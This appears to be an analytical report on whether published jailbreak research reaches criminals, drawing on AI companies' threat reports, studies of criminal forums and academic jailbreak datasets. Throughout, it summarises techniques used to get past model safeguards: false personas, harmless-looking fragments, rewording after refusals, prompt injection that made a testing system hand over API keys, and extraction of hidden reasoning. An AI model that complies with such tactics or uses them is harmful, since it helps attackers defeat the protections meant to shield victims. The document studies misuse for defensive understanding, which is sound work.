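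Other actors did not need a persona because they hid the purpose of their requests. In September 2025 Google found HONESTCUE, malware that prompts Gemini for a short piece of ordinary code, then uses that code to download and run a second malicious program. Google notes that the prompt would not look malicious to anyone who did not know where it came from. Criminals also got several chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, to produce what looked like routine computer advice but contained a harmful command. They advertised public links to the conversations so that victims would follow the advice.

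Some attackers were blocked, including a Chinese group that Google calls UNC795, which used Gemini several days a week to fix its code and do research. Its requests triggered the safeguards, and Gemini did not help when the group tried to create capabilities that Google prohibits. Google says in the May report that, in early 2026, attackers had made no breakthrough against the core security of the leading models. This is consistent with the cases above, because using a false identity or a harmless-looking request does not break a model's safeguards in a technical sense.

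By the autumn, attackers were writing fewer of the prompts themselves. In September SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) described an attacker, probably after money, who had used a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions to build a system of several cooperating AI agents. The system stole thousands of passwords and other login details in under six hours. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of November 2026 describes a broader move from basic prompting to such systems. When attackers divide an attack among many agents, each agent may see only a fragment that looks harmless. Attackers may choose this design for that reason or because it is fast.

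### Stolen keys, spare accounts and other models

Attackers also get past safeguards by keeping their access to a model after the company bans them. This is the main method in the cyber cases of Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Those cases involve six named groups, among them suspected Russian state spies, Chinese-speaking hackers who included two undergraduates, and affiliates of the extortion gang ShinyHunters. Anthropic describes their targets and tools in detail but mentions no paper, no public jailbreak prompt and no cover story like those in its 2025 reports.

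Several groups used stolen API keys. An API key is a code that lets a customer's software use a model and identifies the account to bill. A French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties and media wrote a program to search public software packages for keys that customers had accidentally exposed. He ran his campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys and got into at least 14 of his 42 targets. A ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic points out that thieves can sell stolen keys, make the owners pay for their computing, and make their activity look like the owners'.

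A stolen key does not in itself make Claude more willing to answer, so it does not explain why Claude helped with the hacking. The requests may have looked like ordinary security work, since defenders also scan systems, read code and test flaws. Or Anthropic may know how the groups persuaded Claude and have withheld the method for the same reason that researchers withhold their prompts. Anthropic's silence about papers is therefore only weak evidence that papers played no part.

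Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards against hacking. The groups used the company's other models. That fits the doubters' prediction that attackers will switch to models with weaker safeguards instead of developing better jailbreaks, though Fable and Mythos were also available for only part of the period.

Other attackers obtained extra accounts. Google reported in May 2026 that a China-linked group tried to use a script from the code-sharing site GitHub that automatically opens and cancels premium accounts. Another China-linked group used published software to pool Google, Anthropic and OpenAI accounts. Both cases involve traceable use of published code, but the code manages accounts and isn't safety research.

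Some actors used several models or chose one whose owner could not withdraw it. The February 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a Chinese influence operator who used more than one model. That month, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, but that it did edit the same person's status reports on a wider set of covert operations. The Russian military hacking group APT28 wrote malware that gets its commands from Qwen, an open-weight model, through Hugging Face. Google said this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in live operations. According to Google, the prompts asked for commands to collect system information and copy documents, and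 it mentions no jailbreak.

Anthropic's report gives more detail about refusals in its influence cases than in its cyber cases. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to write pro-Russian radio material and to score the station's journalists. When Claude pointed out that the scoring had a political slant, he kept the criterion but gave it a neutral name. He also asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, he attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. Both times he responded by rewording, which takes no technical knowledge.

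The same report describes an influence operator who was building a course to teach his workflow to others. A company that later caught one of his students could not easily trace the method back to its origin.

### Attacks on the AI companies themselves

A Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020 used prompt injection, a technique that researchers have written about since 2022. An attacker places instructions in material that an AI system will process, and the system follows them as if they came from its owner. GTG-50020 did this to a company that tests AI models, and the company's automated testing system gave him the keys it held for several providers. He then used similar methods to attack about thirty AI companies in four days. He was trying to access a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released, but every attempt failed.

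Because prompt injection is less common than role play, the match is somewhat more informative. But by 2026 security firms, journalists and hobbyists were all writing about prompt injection, so he could have learned it from many sources other than academic papers. He also put this effort into getting a stronger model rather than a better jailbreak. Someone who only wanted answers to forbidden questions could probably have gotten an uncensored model much more easily.

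Another group of attackers, those who try to copy models, is more likely to have read research, because some of them are researchers. They use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distil their own models, but Google's terms forbid distilling Gemini without permission. Google reported in February 2026 that private companies and researchers around the world were trying to do so. One campaign used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini write out its full reasoning, which it normally shows users only in summary. Google says it recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning.

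OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a similar operation that began in July 2026. The operators manipulated their conversations with the models to extract the protected reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or stealing a database. Neither company says where the operators got their methods, but people who train models professionally tend to follow the research on training them. The damage is mainly commercial, though Google warns that a copy of a coding model could run without the original's safeguards.

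### Grading the techniques

The table grades each kind of technique by the best evidence that any of these cases provides.

| Technique | Who used it | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Pasting in a public jailbreak prompt | Government-backed groups, in 2025 or earlier | Traceable use of a public prompt, which may not have come from research |
| Posing as a contestant, student or authorised tester | Chinese and Iranian state-linked hackers, an extortionist | Match |
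| Giving the model an expert persona | APT31, UNC2814 | Match |
| Asking for small, harmless-looking pieces | Russian-speaking criminals, the makers of HONESTCUE | Match |
| Rewording a request after a refusal | Propaganda operator in the Central African Republic | Match |
| Prompt injection against AI companies | GTG-50020 | Match |
| Extracting a model's hidden reasoning | Companies and researchers copying models | Match |
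| Stolen keys and pooled accounts | Activist, extortion gang, Chinese groups | None for safety research |

Most of the techniques that match published research are ones people could easily think of themselves, such as the bank fraudster's role play, so the matches are weak evidence of a link to the research. Rewording requests and keeping them small are probably at least as common as role play. The capture-the-flag pretext is rarer, but the log shows that the attacker was refused and then tried again, so trial and error is a good alternative explanation.

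Some published techniques would be much stronger evidence that an attacker had drawn on research. For example, researchers have built programs that automatically search for strings of characters that make a model comply, and the results often look like gibberish. Such a string in an attacker's conversation would be hard to explain without the research, and investigators would probably notice it. None of the cases above contains one, which is modest evidence that these actors had not come across the most technical attack papers, or that simpler methods had worked well enough for them.

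These attackers do sometimes read technical publications. The Chinese group APT41 repeatedly gave Gemini the instruction pages of open-source tools and asked it to explain them. Google also saw attackers experiment with a public collection of more than 85,000 software flaws that Chinese security researchers had reported between 2010 and 2016, in a format made for AI coding assistants. According to Anthropic, one extortionist appeared to collect security researchers' reports to companies about their flaws, and the Chinese-speaking group looked up existing demonstrations of attacks before writing its own. The first two cases are clear exposure, and loading the collection into a model is also traceable use.

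All of that material concerns software security, and some of it is what Hughes and colleagues would expect hackers to borrow. So a lack of interest in technical reading is unlikely to explain why no jailbreak paper appears in these cases. The attackers may not have needed one, since a false identity or a stolen key was enough. Or some may have read one without the company seeing it. Google knows about APT41's reading only because the group pasted the pages into Gemini.

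## Where criminal forums get their methods

Underground forums are a better place than AI companies' records to learn where attackers get their methods, because users ask for jailbreaks, share them and complain when they stop working. The most extensive evidence comes from the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, where Hughes and colleagues studied what forum users have written about AI since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

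### How the Cambridge researchers studied the forums

Hughes and colleagues searched the CrimeBB collection for thirteen terms, including "AI", "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt", and kept the full thread wherever a term appeared. This gave them 97,895 threads from November 2022 to 10 December 2025. They later extended the period to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290. The last seven months added about 77,000 threads, compared with 98,000 in the first three years, though some of that rise may reflect changes in what the centre collects.

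The researchers used a topic model, a program that groups texts with similar content, to sort the first set of threads into 122 topics. They identified 11 that concerned AI, none of which ever exceeded 100 threads in a month. One covered both jailbreaks and WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals, and discussion of that topic increased a few months after ChatGPT appeared.

The program needs at least ten similar threads to form a topic, and it leaves the rest unsorted. When the researchers checked it against six boards devoted to AI, it had left 43.7% of their threads unsorted. A handful of threads about a new jailbreak paper would probably have been left unsorted too.

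Two researchers then read 3,203 threads closely. They came from three samples:

- 300 threads chosen at random across forums and dates
- 300 threads chosen from across the topics
- 2,603 threads that a language model had flagged as being about AI-assisted coding or hacking

Roughly 80% of the flagged threads were relevant, but on their own they would have been misleading. The researchers had asked the language model to look for talk about coding, so it missed uses of AI that were much more common. The other 600 threads are therefore better evidence on jailbreaks. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 further discussions and spent about five hours on the copied forum pages themselves.

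### Jailbreaks that last a week

Forum users were keen on jailbreaks and had some early success with them. After late 2024 they became frustrated because working methods were hard to find, and most stopped working within a few days or a week. Many turned to well-known jailbreaks for open-weight models run on their own computers, where no company can fix the weakness. But those models were slower and usually much less capable.

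Jailbreaks don't work for long, which limits the damage a published method can do, as with the copied prompts that failed on Gemini. But it also means forum users always need new methods, and attack papers are one place to find them.

Hughes and colleagues found no notable discussion of complex adversarial prompting, which much of the research literature is about. This finding comes from a passage about new criminal targets, such as the AI systems that businesses use, so it may not cover every kind of jailbreak. They also expected to find groups working together to improve prompts, as people who make AI images do, but didn't. Users asked for and shared jailbreaks but seldom developed them together.

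Some users thought of jailbreaking as a form of social engineering, a skill they already had. Social engineering is the hacker's term for manipulating people, for example by talking an employee into revealing a password. In late 2025 one user advised others to lead a chatbot gradually towards a forbidden subject, explaining, "It's just social engineering except its AI." (The researchers altered quotations slightly to protect the people who wrote them.) This advice matches published attacks that also work gradually. But confidence tricksters have always worked up to their real request step by step, so a forum with many of them would hardly need a paper to suggest it.

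The jailbreaks became more elaborate in 2026, as companies got better at blocking the simple ones. A post from the second quarter described a trick that combined models from two companies in one conversation. This is more technical than role play, so it is more likely to draw on research, but Hughes and colleagues do not say where the user got it. Their evidence for 2026 is also more limited, since they read 575 threads from the extended data and the language model had chosen most of them.

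### Links to research papers

Hughes and colleagues did not count how often forum users linked to research papers, and their close reading could easily have missed such links if they were rare. Suppose that one in every thousand of the 97,895 threads contained one, or about 98 threads. A random sample of 600 threads would then include none of them about 55% of the time:

0.999^600 ≈ 0.55

If one thread in a hundred had a link, the close reading would have had only about a 0.2% chance of finding none. So it could have revealed a widespread habit of citing papers, but not an occasional one. The researcher who read 20,000 more discussions had a better chance of seeing such links, but was sorting posts by theme, not recording where each method came from.

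Counting links to research papers on criminal forums would be fairly easy. Academics can access CrimeBB under licence and could search it for the addresses of sites where researchers post papers. The count would leave out anyone who read a paper but did not link to it.

Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) did come across links to papers. For *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, they worked with Flare Systems, a company that monitors criminal forums and employs Paquette. Its search tool returned 12,707 threads on malicious uses of AI from January to July 2025. The researchers reviewed these for relevance and kept 163, from 21 forums.

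Most of the posts about jailbreaking explained general principles, such as role play, or offered ready-to-use prompts. But some shared academic papers on new jailbreak methods and considered how useful they would be for cybercrime. Dupont and colleagues do not say how many posts did this.

In one quoted example, a member of XSS, a Russian-language forum that vets its members, posted the title of the paper *InfoFlood* and a link to it on 9 July 2025. *InfoFlood* describes a way to jailbreak models by overloading them with information, and it had come out only the month before. The post shows exposure to published safety research, unlike the software manuals that the Chinese group APT41 pasted into Gemini, and it shows that at least one person on a criminal forum was following the literature closely.

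Nothing in the post shows that anyone tried the method. The poster may not have been a criminal, because police and security analysts join these forums under false identities and post regularly to keep their cover. Dupont and colleagues warn that an unknown share of the messages they studied came from such people.

The researchers also replaced every username with an invented one. Someone with the same invented name as the person who posted the link explained on XSS that a criminal chatbot called GhostGPT was really a jailbroken ChatGPT, and warned others to keep identifying details out of their prompts. If the researchers always gave the same person the same new name, the person who posted the link was a knowledgeable regular. This would fit the idea that a few skilled people bring in methods and everyone else learns from them.

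News about safety testing also reaches the forums. In May 2025 someone on another vetted forum, Exploit.in, offered to pay for a Claude jailbreak. A member replied that Claude was difficult, citing as proof that its developers had recently offered $15,000 to $20,000 for a jailbreak. He had evidently heard about a reward programme for researchers. In this case the news gave a would-be attacker a reason to give up or try another model.

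About 45% of the threads that Dupont and colleagues kept came from XSS and Exploit.in, while Hughes and colleagues studied forums that anyone can join. That may be why Dupont and colleagues found participants with high technical expertise in 31.9% of their threads, and why the papers appeared in their data. The most skilled criminals may not discuss their methods on either kind of forum.

### WormGPT and its successors

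Many forum users prefer to buy a chatbot that someone else has already jailbroken. The best-known brand, WormGPT, appeared in June 2023. According to The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*, it ran on an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI and shut down after the journalist Brian Krebs identified its creator.

Hughes and colleagues quote a statement from the makers of an unnamed tool that closely matches WormGPT. The makers complained about press coverage and called their product "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". They said it used GPT-J, an EleutherAI model, and that anyone could do as well or better with a well-known jailbreak. By then the makers had a reason to make the product sound harmless, but the more critical forum members had long said the same.

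If that account is right, WormGPT is a traceable use of published model weights. But EleutherAI released GPT-J for general research rather than as safety research, and the model had no safeguards for a published attack to defeat.

The fullest study of this market is *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), which uses data gathered in 2023. Only 14 of the 212 malicious AI applications it covers were services for sale on underground marketplaces and forums. The other 198 were chatbots that people had built on Poe and FlowGPT, public websites where users can customise a mainstream model and share the result.

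Lin and colleagues obtained nine of the 14 services, mostly by buying them. They also paid for WormGPT and two other products but never received access, and other WormGPT buyers complained online of the same problem. Two cryptocurrency addresses belonging to WormGPT still took in $28,325 between July and September 2023. Among the services that worked, a higher price did not mean better results.

Some of the services relied on models with few or no safeguards. WolfGPT and Evil-GPT, for example, passed requests to older OpenAI models without any jailbreak. Other services put a jailbreak prompt in front of a mainstream model such as GPT-3.5. Lin and colleagues recovered 182 jailbreak prompts, 179 from Poe and FlowGPT and three from the services for sale.

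Lin and colleagues compared the prompts used by criminal AI services with 744 jailbreak prompts already public and found similar language. A service called EscapeGPT told its model to play an evil character who breaks the rules, much like a prompt on a website where people shared jailbreaks. Sellers probably took such prompts from hobbyists, though the researchers did not trace who had written them.

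Lin and colleagues then published all 182 prompts so that AI companies could improve their safeguards. They had copied the prompts from the public websites and the criminal market, so finding one on a forum today would not show that its user had read *Malla*.

The products were poor. Lin and colleagues asked the nine services to write programs that exploited two software flaws. Of the 50 programs they received, only 22 ran, and none of those exploited the flaws. Test participants also recognised the services' phishing emails slightly more often than ordinary ones (78% against 69%). Models have improved greatly since 2023, so these results are weak evidence of what a similar service could do now.

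The WormGPT name survived the original product. The Record reports that researchers at the security company Cato Networks examined two later versions on BreachForums, one from October 2024 and one from February 2025. One ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, and the other on xAI's Grok. Their makers used a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything, to tell the model to ignore its usual rules. Sellers of such tools typically charged €60 to €100 a month.

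Forum users have become suspicious of criminal AI products. Dupont and colleagues counted 27 such tools in the threads they studied, and 21 of them came up only once or twice. WormGPT came up most often, in 13 of the 50 threads on the subject, but some experienced members dismissed it and its rivals as scams or jailbroken versions of ordinary chatbots. Hughes and colleagues found that talk about such tools had declined since early 2024, and that users had largely moved on to jailbreaking mainstream models themselves.

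Customers of these services never see the jailbreak behind them, so the concern that published research gives criminals a roadmap depends on what the sellers read. The sellers that researchers have examined seem to have used common prompts or models without safeguards.

### Copying from the open web

*AI in the underground*, by the security company Sophos, describes a similar scene up to April 2026. Sophos did not verify the capabilities that sellers claimed. Its researchers saw newcomers asking for help with basic setup, while users who called themselves experienced shared prompt templates and advice. The jailbreak techniques they discussed included role play, multi-stage requests and repeated refinement, all of which match published research only weakly.

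One of Sophos' examples shows how quickly public material can reach criminal forums. On 9 April 2026 someone on X described PolyEngine, a program that hides malware from antivirus tools, and linked to its code on GitHub. The next day the administrator of the ReadTheManual forum posted a description in almost the same words. Either he copied the post or both came from a common source. PolyEngine is not AI safety research, and Sophos does not report that anyone used it. But if the administrator could repeat a post about a hacking tool within a day, he could do the same with one about a new jailbreak paper.

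Since the start of 2026, Sophos has also seen more people offering to hire AI specialists, including prompt engineers, who could apply a technical paper for them. In the same period, forum members discussed Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, its flaw-finding model. Some were sceptical, and many speculated about what such models would make possible. The announcement described a dangerous capability but contained no method they could copy.

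These studies agree that forum users rely mostly on mainstream models, share fairly simple jailbreaks, and often distrust versions made for criminals. *All the Pieces Matter!*, a 2026 study of fraud on the dark-web forum Dread, is consistent with this. It found 62% of the AI-related content in a single hacking community and concluded that users were fitting AI into their existing ways of building skills. The agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because Dread, XSS and BreachForums each appear in more than one of the studies.

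Security vendors tend to describe faster change. In *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, Emma Stevens describes users on forums, Telegram channels and GitHub moving from fixed prompts to disguised requests, automatic retries and tests on several models at once between July 2025 and July 2026. Bitsight sells threat intelligence, so it benefits when customers think the danger is growing. But Hughes and colleagues also saw more elaborate jailbreaks in 2026, which makes her account more believable.

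Stevens also says that many of the jailbreaks traded earlier were unverified and often did not work, and that prompts from 2023 are still circulating. A vendor has little to gain from saying so. Because old prompts still circulate, a method's presence on a forum is weak evidence of when its users learned it.

The places listed include GitHub, where researchers, hobbyists and criminals all publish code. But Stevens does not compare any forum tool with research code in the summary.

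### Trim's tutorial and his product

The best-documented case of a forum jailbreaker becoming a vendor is that of a Russian-speaking man who calls himself Trim. Maor (2026) describes him in *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform*, an article for his employer, Cato Networks, which sells network security. Maor presents Trim as a blueprint that the whole criminal underground is starting to follow, but one seller is not much evidence for that.

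Maor reports that on 13 March 2026 Trim joined a Russian-language forum and posted a free guide to jailbreaking Anthropic's Claude Opus. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* gives the date as 31 March, though its account relies on Cato. Trim explained that he was new to the forum and wanted to earn trust.

His guide described six named techniques, including posing as a legitimate auditor and repeating a refused request with an excuse and softer wording. He claimed that the second worked 90% of the time. Maor repeats this figure without reporting any test of it. If Claude still refused, he recommended switching to other models, including an open-weight model with its refusals removed, run on a rented server. Another user posted a detailed technical reply confirming that the methods worked.

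On 21 June Trim returned with AI Pentest Checker, a product that scans websites for weaknesses. It combined fourteen conventional scanning tools with two AI models. Claude Opus 4.8 helped follow up the most serious weaknesses, and a Chinese model, GLM-5, wrote reports. Trim said the tool could examine a site and produce a report in under ten minutes. He gave the first fifty testers free access and looked for partners to help him make money from it. Maor calls the tool commercially deployed but reports no paying customer.

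At most, Trim's jailbreak methods match ones in published research. Maor names no paper as their source, and Trim presented them as techniques his own income depended on. He may have worked them out himself or picked them up from other forum users. In May 2025, ten months before his guide, a member of XSS recommended telling a model that the company in question had given permission for a security test, which is close to Trim's auditor story. Anthropic also described an extortionist who used such a pretext in its August 2025 threat report, so Trim could even have got the idea from a public report by the company he was attacking.

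Trim also said that his tool used a modified version of a leaked system prompt from Claude Fable 5, a more powerful Anthropic model. Several people could have supplied the prompt. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, and *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026), by ZeroFox, another security company, reports that on 10 June a Russian-speaking user of the forum ReHub claimed to have extracted the system prompt and bypassed it. The user shared a file and an explanation, but ZeroFox does not say that it tested them.

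A well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator also published what he said was the prompt, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. Anthropic did not confirm that it was authentic.

If Trim really used one of these texts, his method can be traced to a leak from a company's product. That isn't use of published safety research, because Anthropic did not release the prompt as a finding and neither man presented it as a study. Pliny's post is the closest to a borderline case, since he publicly shows how to get past safeguards, as attack papers do. Confirming that Trim used one of these texts would require comparing his prompt with the versions in circulation, and Maor reports no such comparison.

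Maor argues that the leak matters because an attacker who knows a model's exact rules can design requests to avoid them. That would help someone attacking Fable 5, but Trim's tool ran on Opus 4.8. Maor also treats the system prompt as the main barrier between Fable 5 and criminal use. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic's response to the June jailbreak claims instead emphasised classifiers, which are separate programs that check for dangerous content and would keep running even if an attacker had a copy of the system prompt.

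The leaked prompt therefore probably made little difference to Trim. He was already teaching people to jailbreak an Opus model three months before Fable 5 came out, and the conventional scanners in his tool needed no jailbreak. Naming Anthropic's newest model may have helped him mainly as advertising.

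## Whether jailbreak communities learn from academics or the reverse

Criminals often use jailbreaks that hobbyists wrote and posted in public. If the hobbyists get their methods from papers, published safety research reaches criminals indirectly. If researchers mostly collect what hobbyists have already posted, a prompt that appears both in a paper and in a criminal's chat probably started with the hobbyists. In the first year after ChatGPT's release, methods seem to have moved mainly from hobbyists to researchers. The evidence for later years is thinner, and few studies have looked for movement from researchers to hobbyists.

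### How hobbyists' prompts became research data

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) draws on interviews from December 2022 and January 2023 with 28 people who were openly trying to make language models misbehave. Most did it out of curiosity or for fun, and they picked up ideas from each other on Twitter, Reddit and Discord. One interviewee thought the active group on Twitter was a dozen people at most.

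Companies' professional testers also learned from these hobbyists. One tester said their team first attacked an AI system with an algorithmic framework from academic research, but for later systems went "back to square one" and did what Twitter users had been doing.

Some of the hobbyists were also researchers. The interviewees included an assistant professor, a PhD student and several research scientists, as well as an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. A method that one of them posted on Twitter could therefore have come from a researcher without ever appearing in a paper.

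"Do Anything Now", the best-known early jailbreak, fairly clearly predates the academic paper named after it. Inie and colleagues used "dan" as a label for passages in their interviews, so people were discussing the jailbreak by January 2023. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) came out in August, at least six months later.

Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 from 14 sources across Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and existing open datasets. Users of these platforms had identified 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks, and the researchers checked a sample of the labels by hand. The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, about 79% of which shared only one. But 28 accounts kept revising jailbreaks for more than 100 days and produced nine each on average.

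Until August 2023 people shared most jailbreaks on Reddit and Discord, but from September more than three-quarters came from websites, mainly FlowGPT, where Lin and colleagues also found many of the malicious chatbots they studied. Another site, JailbreakChat, collected only jailbreaks and let visitors vote on how well they worked. It held 79 prompts and stopped updating after May 2023.

Several research projects have used JailbreakChat. Inie and colleagues describe one that sorted 78 of the site's prompts into ten types. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) used votes on the site to estimate the day each prompt went viral in 2023, then simulated how novice and experienced users would choose among them.

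Shen and colleagues tested the jailbreak prompts they had collected on six models and identified five that worked about 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One of the five had been online for more than 240 days. They reported their findings to companies including OpenAI and promised to share their code and data. A hobbyist who read the paper would learn little about inventing jailbreaks, since hobbyists had written the prompts, but would learn which ones worked best. Researchers can therefore help attackers without inventing any jailbreaks themselves.

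That help would have been short-lived for most of the prompts. About 71% of them worked less than a tenth of the time on the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in November 2023.

### Users' tactics and academic attack tools

Shen and colleagues studied prompts that people chose to share, while *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), from the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and other institutions, studied what people typed to chatbots. Its researchers filtered two large collections of real conversations down to 16,854 prompts that seemed designed to get around safeguards. They read about 200 and identified 35 tactics, then had GPT-4 look for those and any others in the rest. GPT-4 found 105,438 uses of a tactic, which the researchers grouped into 5,688 distinct tactics.

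The same search on attacks generated by three academic methods found only 118 to 162 distinct tactics for each, far fewer than it found among users' attacks. This is weak evidence that users are more inventive than researchers, because each academic method contributed only about 400 prompts, and a larger collection will nearly always contain more tactics.

The study's figures allow a fairer comparison. It also searched 666 prompts from the "Do Anything Now" collection and found 510 distinct tactics:

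hobbyists' shared prompts: 510 / 666 ≈ 0.77 distinct tactics per prompt

best academic method: 162 / 400 ≈ 0.41 distinct tactics per prompt

The hobbyists' tactics were still more varied, even though their larger collection should have lowered their figure, since tactics repeat more often as a collection grows. Their prompts also combined more tactics at a time, 6.6 on average against 4.7 at most for the academic methods. So in 2023 and early 2024, hobbyists had little need for academic papers as a source of varied tactics. Academic methods could still have been better at particular tasks, such as breaking a model that resisted everything users had tried.

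*WildTeaming* introduced a program that combines users' jailbreak tactics into new attacks, and released its code along with 262,000 training examples meant to help developers make models safer. AutoDAN, an earlier academic attack program, also starts from jailbreaks that people wrote by hand. If a hobbyist ran either program today, an analyst could count that as traceable use of published safety research. But the ideas in the program would have come from other hobbyists, and the researchers would have contributed the automation.

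### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) is the closest successor to the work of Shen and colleagues. It used custom programs to monitor Reddit, Discord, GitHub and X, gathered 198 attacks posted from January to May 2025, and tested them on nine commercial models. Attacks that relied on psychological manipulation did significantly better than technical ones. This suggests that people who shared jailbreaks in early 2025 still had little reason to learn difficult technical methods.

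Gasmi and colleagues also say that online communities often find weaknesses weeks or months before formal security assessments do. Their main example, "Do Anything Now", is old. Their own collection is not a good test of the claim, because some of the 198 "community" attacks may have been researchers' own work. The program that searched GitHub looked in repositories of AI security research, and the one for X followed security researchers.

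Some researchers still start from what users post. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 people who had made or reused datasets for attacking models. One became interested after seeing Reddit users share conversations in which ChatGPT gave details about robbery. Another found an online community discussing how to "tame" a humanlike chatbot and collected the posts to study them. Four of the 22 built datasets from people's conversations with models, one of them by running jailbreaking competitions.

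Ten interviewees reused existing datasets, often AdvBench, a list of harmful requests written by other researchers. Some did so to compare their results fairly with earlier papers. Much academic work on jailbreaks therefore now builds on other academic work. The interviews may have taken place well before the paper came out in 2026, because one interviewee said the field was only about a year and a half old and dated its start to ChatGPT's release.

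Twenty of the 22 saw their work as searching a huge space of possible prompts, and they judged the search by its success rate and coverage. One said he disliked research that only rewrites prompts because it contributes little technically. If academics value automated search over clever wording, their newer methods may become harder for a hobbyist to copy by hand, though released code would remove much of that difficulty.

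Jailbreakers have also spread out across platforms since 2023. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* reports work by Ryan Aliapoulios of Open Measures, a company that monitors online platforms. He says people discover jailbreaking methods on the message board 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on the messaging service Telegram. They use X for promotion and to direct people to the other sites, though Aliapoulios calls this his own interpretation more than a finding from data.

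His account of Discord differs from what Hughes and colleagues saw on criminal forums, where users seldom improved jailbreaks together. Both could be right if the joint work happens on Discord and forum users mostly see the results. Discord would then be the best place to look for the influence of papers, but it is one of the harder places to search because people can enter a server only through an invitation link. Shen and colleagues found the six servers they studied through a server directory.

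X is another likely meeting point. Security researchers post there, and the near-identical PolyEngine posts suggest that at least one criminal forum's administrator may read it. But IT Brew mentions no academic paper as the source of anything that Aliapoulios's jailbreakers use or sell.

### Signs of methods coming from papers

The clearest sign that academic papers reach jailbreakers is still the link to *InfoFlood* on the criminal forum XSS, which is evidence of exposure among that forum's users but not among hobbyists.

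There are only hints that hobbyists borrow from academics. Inie and colleagues sorted their interview material under 265 labels, nine of which were for particular tools people used, and one of those nine was "academic templates". So at least one interviewee talked about using something from academia. A single label cannot show how common such borrowing was, and the interviews took place within about two months of ChatGPT's release, when there were few academic jailbreaks to borrow.

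Public prompt collections might provide better evidence. AIPRM, a browser extension with a prompt library, lists each prompt's source and author, so a researcher could count how many prompts credit a paper. Shen and colleagues recorded who shared each jailbreak, where they shared it, and what kind of attack it was. Their data could show that two prompts belong to the same family, but not whether the first person to post one had just read a paper.

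Attacks from automated tools should be much easier to recognise. *WildTeaming* measured the perplexity of different attacks, a score that is higher for less predictable text. Attacks in ordinary language scored between about 8 and 14, while those from GCG, a well-known academic program that searches for gibberish-like strings, scored between about 2,300 and 4,300. If many hobbyists had started pasting in such strings, anyone measuring the perplexity of their messages would have noticed.

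### Creo's study of two million conversations

Creo and colleagues measured the predictability of users' messages, along with many other features. Their warning about laypeople copying researchers' attacks rests on comparing jailbreaks with ordinary conversation. If users' own jailbreaks are simple, academic research may be the only source of truly new and highly complex ones.

They combined six public datasets containing 2,224,629 conversations:

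| Dataset | Conversations | Who was talking to the models |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | 1,000,000 | General public |
| WildChat | 990,372 | General public |
| ShareGPT | 90,665 | ChatGPT users who chose to share their conversations |
| GRT2 | 72,050 | Participants at the DEF CON 32 hacker conference |
| OASST2 | 65,143 | General public |
| GRT1 | 6,399 | Participants at DEF CON 31 |

The logs did not show what users intended, so the study defined a jailbreak by its outcome. Software gave each message a toxicity score from 0 to 1, based on how abusive or offensive it was. If the user's side and the model's side both scored above 0.5, the conversation counted as a successful jailbreak. If only the user's side did, it counted as an unsuccessful one. This gave 36,288 successful jailbreaks, 73,941 unsuccessful ones and 2,114,400 ordinary conversations.

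The main analysis used a sample of 103,981 conversations, less than 5% of the total. Creo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers from each dataset and each type of conversation, so that the two largest datasets would not dominate. They then compared successful jailbreaks, unsuccessful jailbreaks and ordinary conversations in pairs on twelve measures of complexity, such as length, variety of vocabulary and how far the text could be compressed, making 36 comparisons in total.

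For each comparison they calculated a statistic called Cliff's delta. To compare jailbreaks with ordinary messages on length, for example, we repeatedly pick one message of each kind at random:

δ = share of pairs in which the jailbreak is longer − share in which the ordinary message is longer

A delta of 1 would mean that every jailbreak is longer than every ordinary message, and 0 would mean that neither kind tends to be longer. The average over all 36 comparisons was 0.016, which means that the jailbreak would be longer in about 50.8% of pairs if ties are rare.

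This average makes the differences look a little smaller than they were. Some deltas are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel out. Successful jailbreaks were longer than ordinary messages (0.20), but had less varied vocabulary (−0.18) and a lower compression score (−0.16). From the average and the standard deviation, 0.085, we can calculate the typical size of a difference whatever its direction:

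√(0.016² + 0.085²) ≈ 0.09

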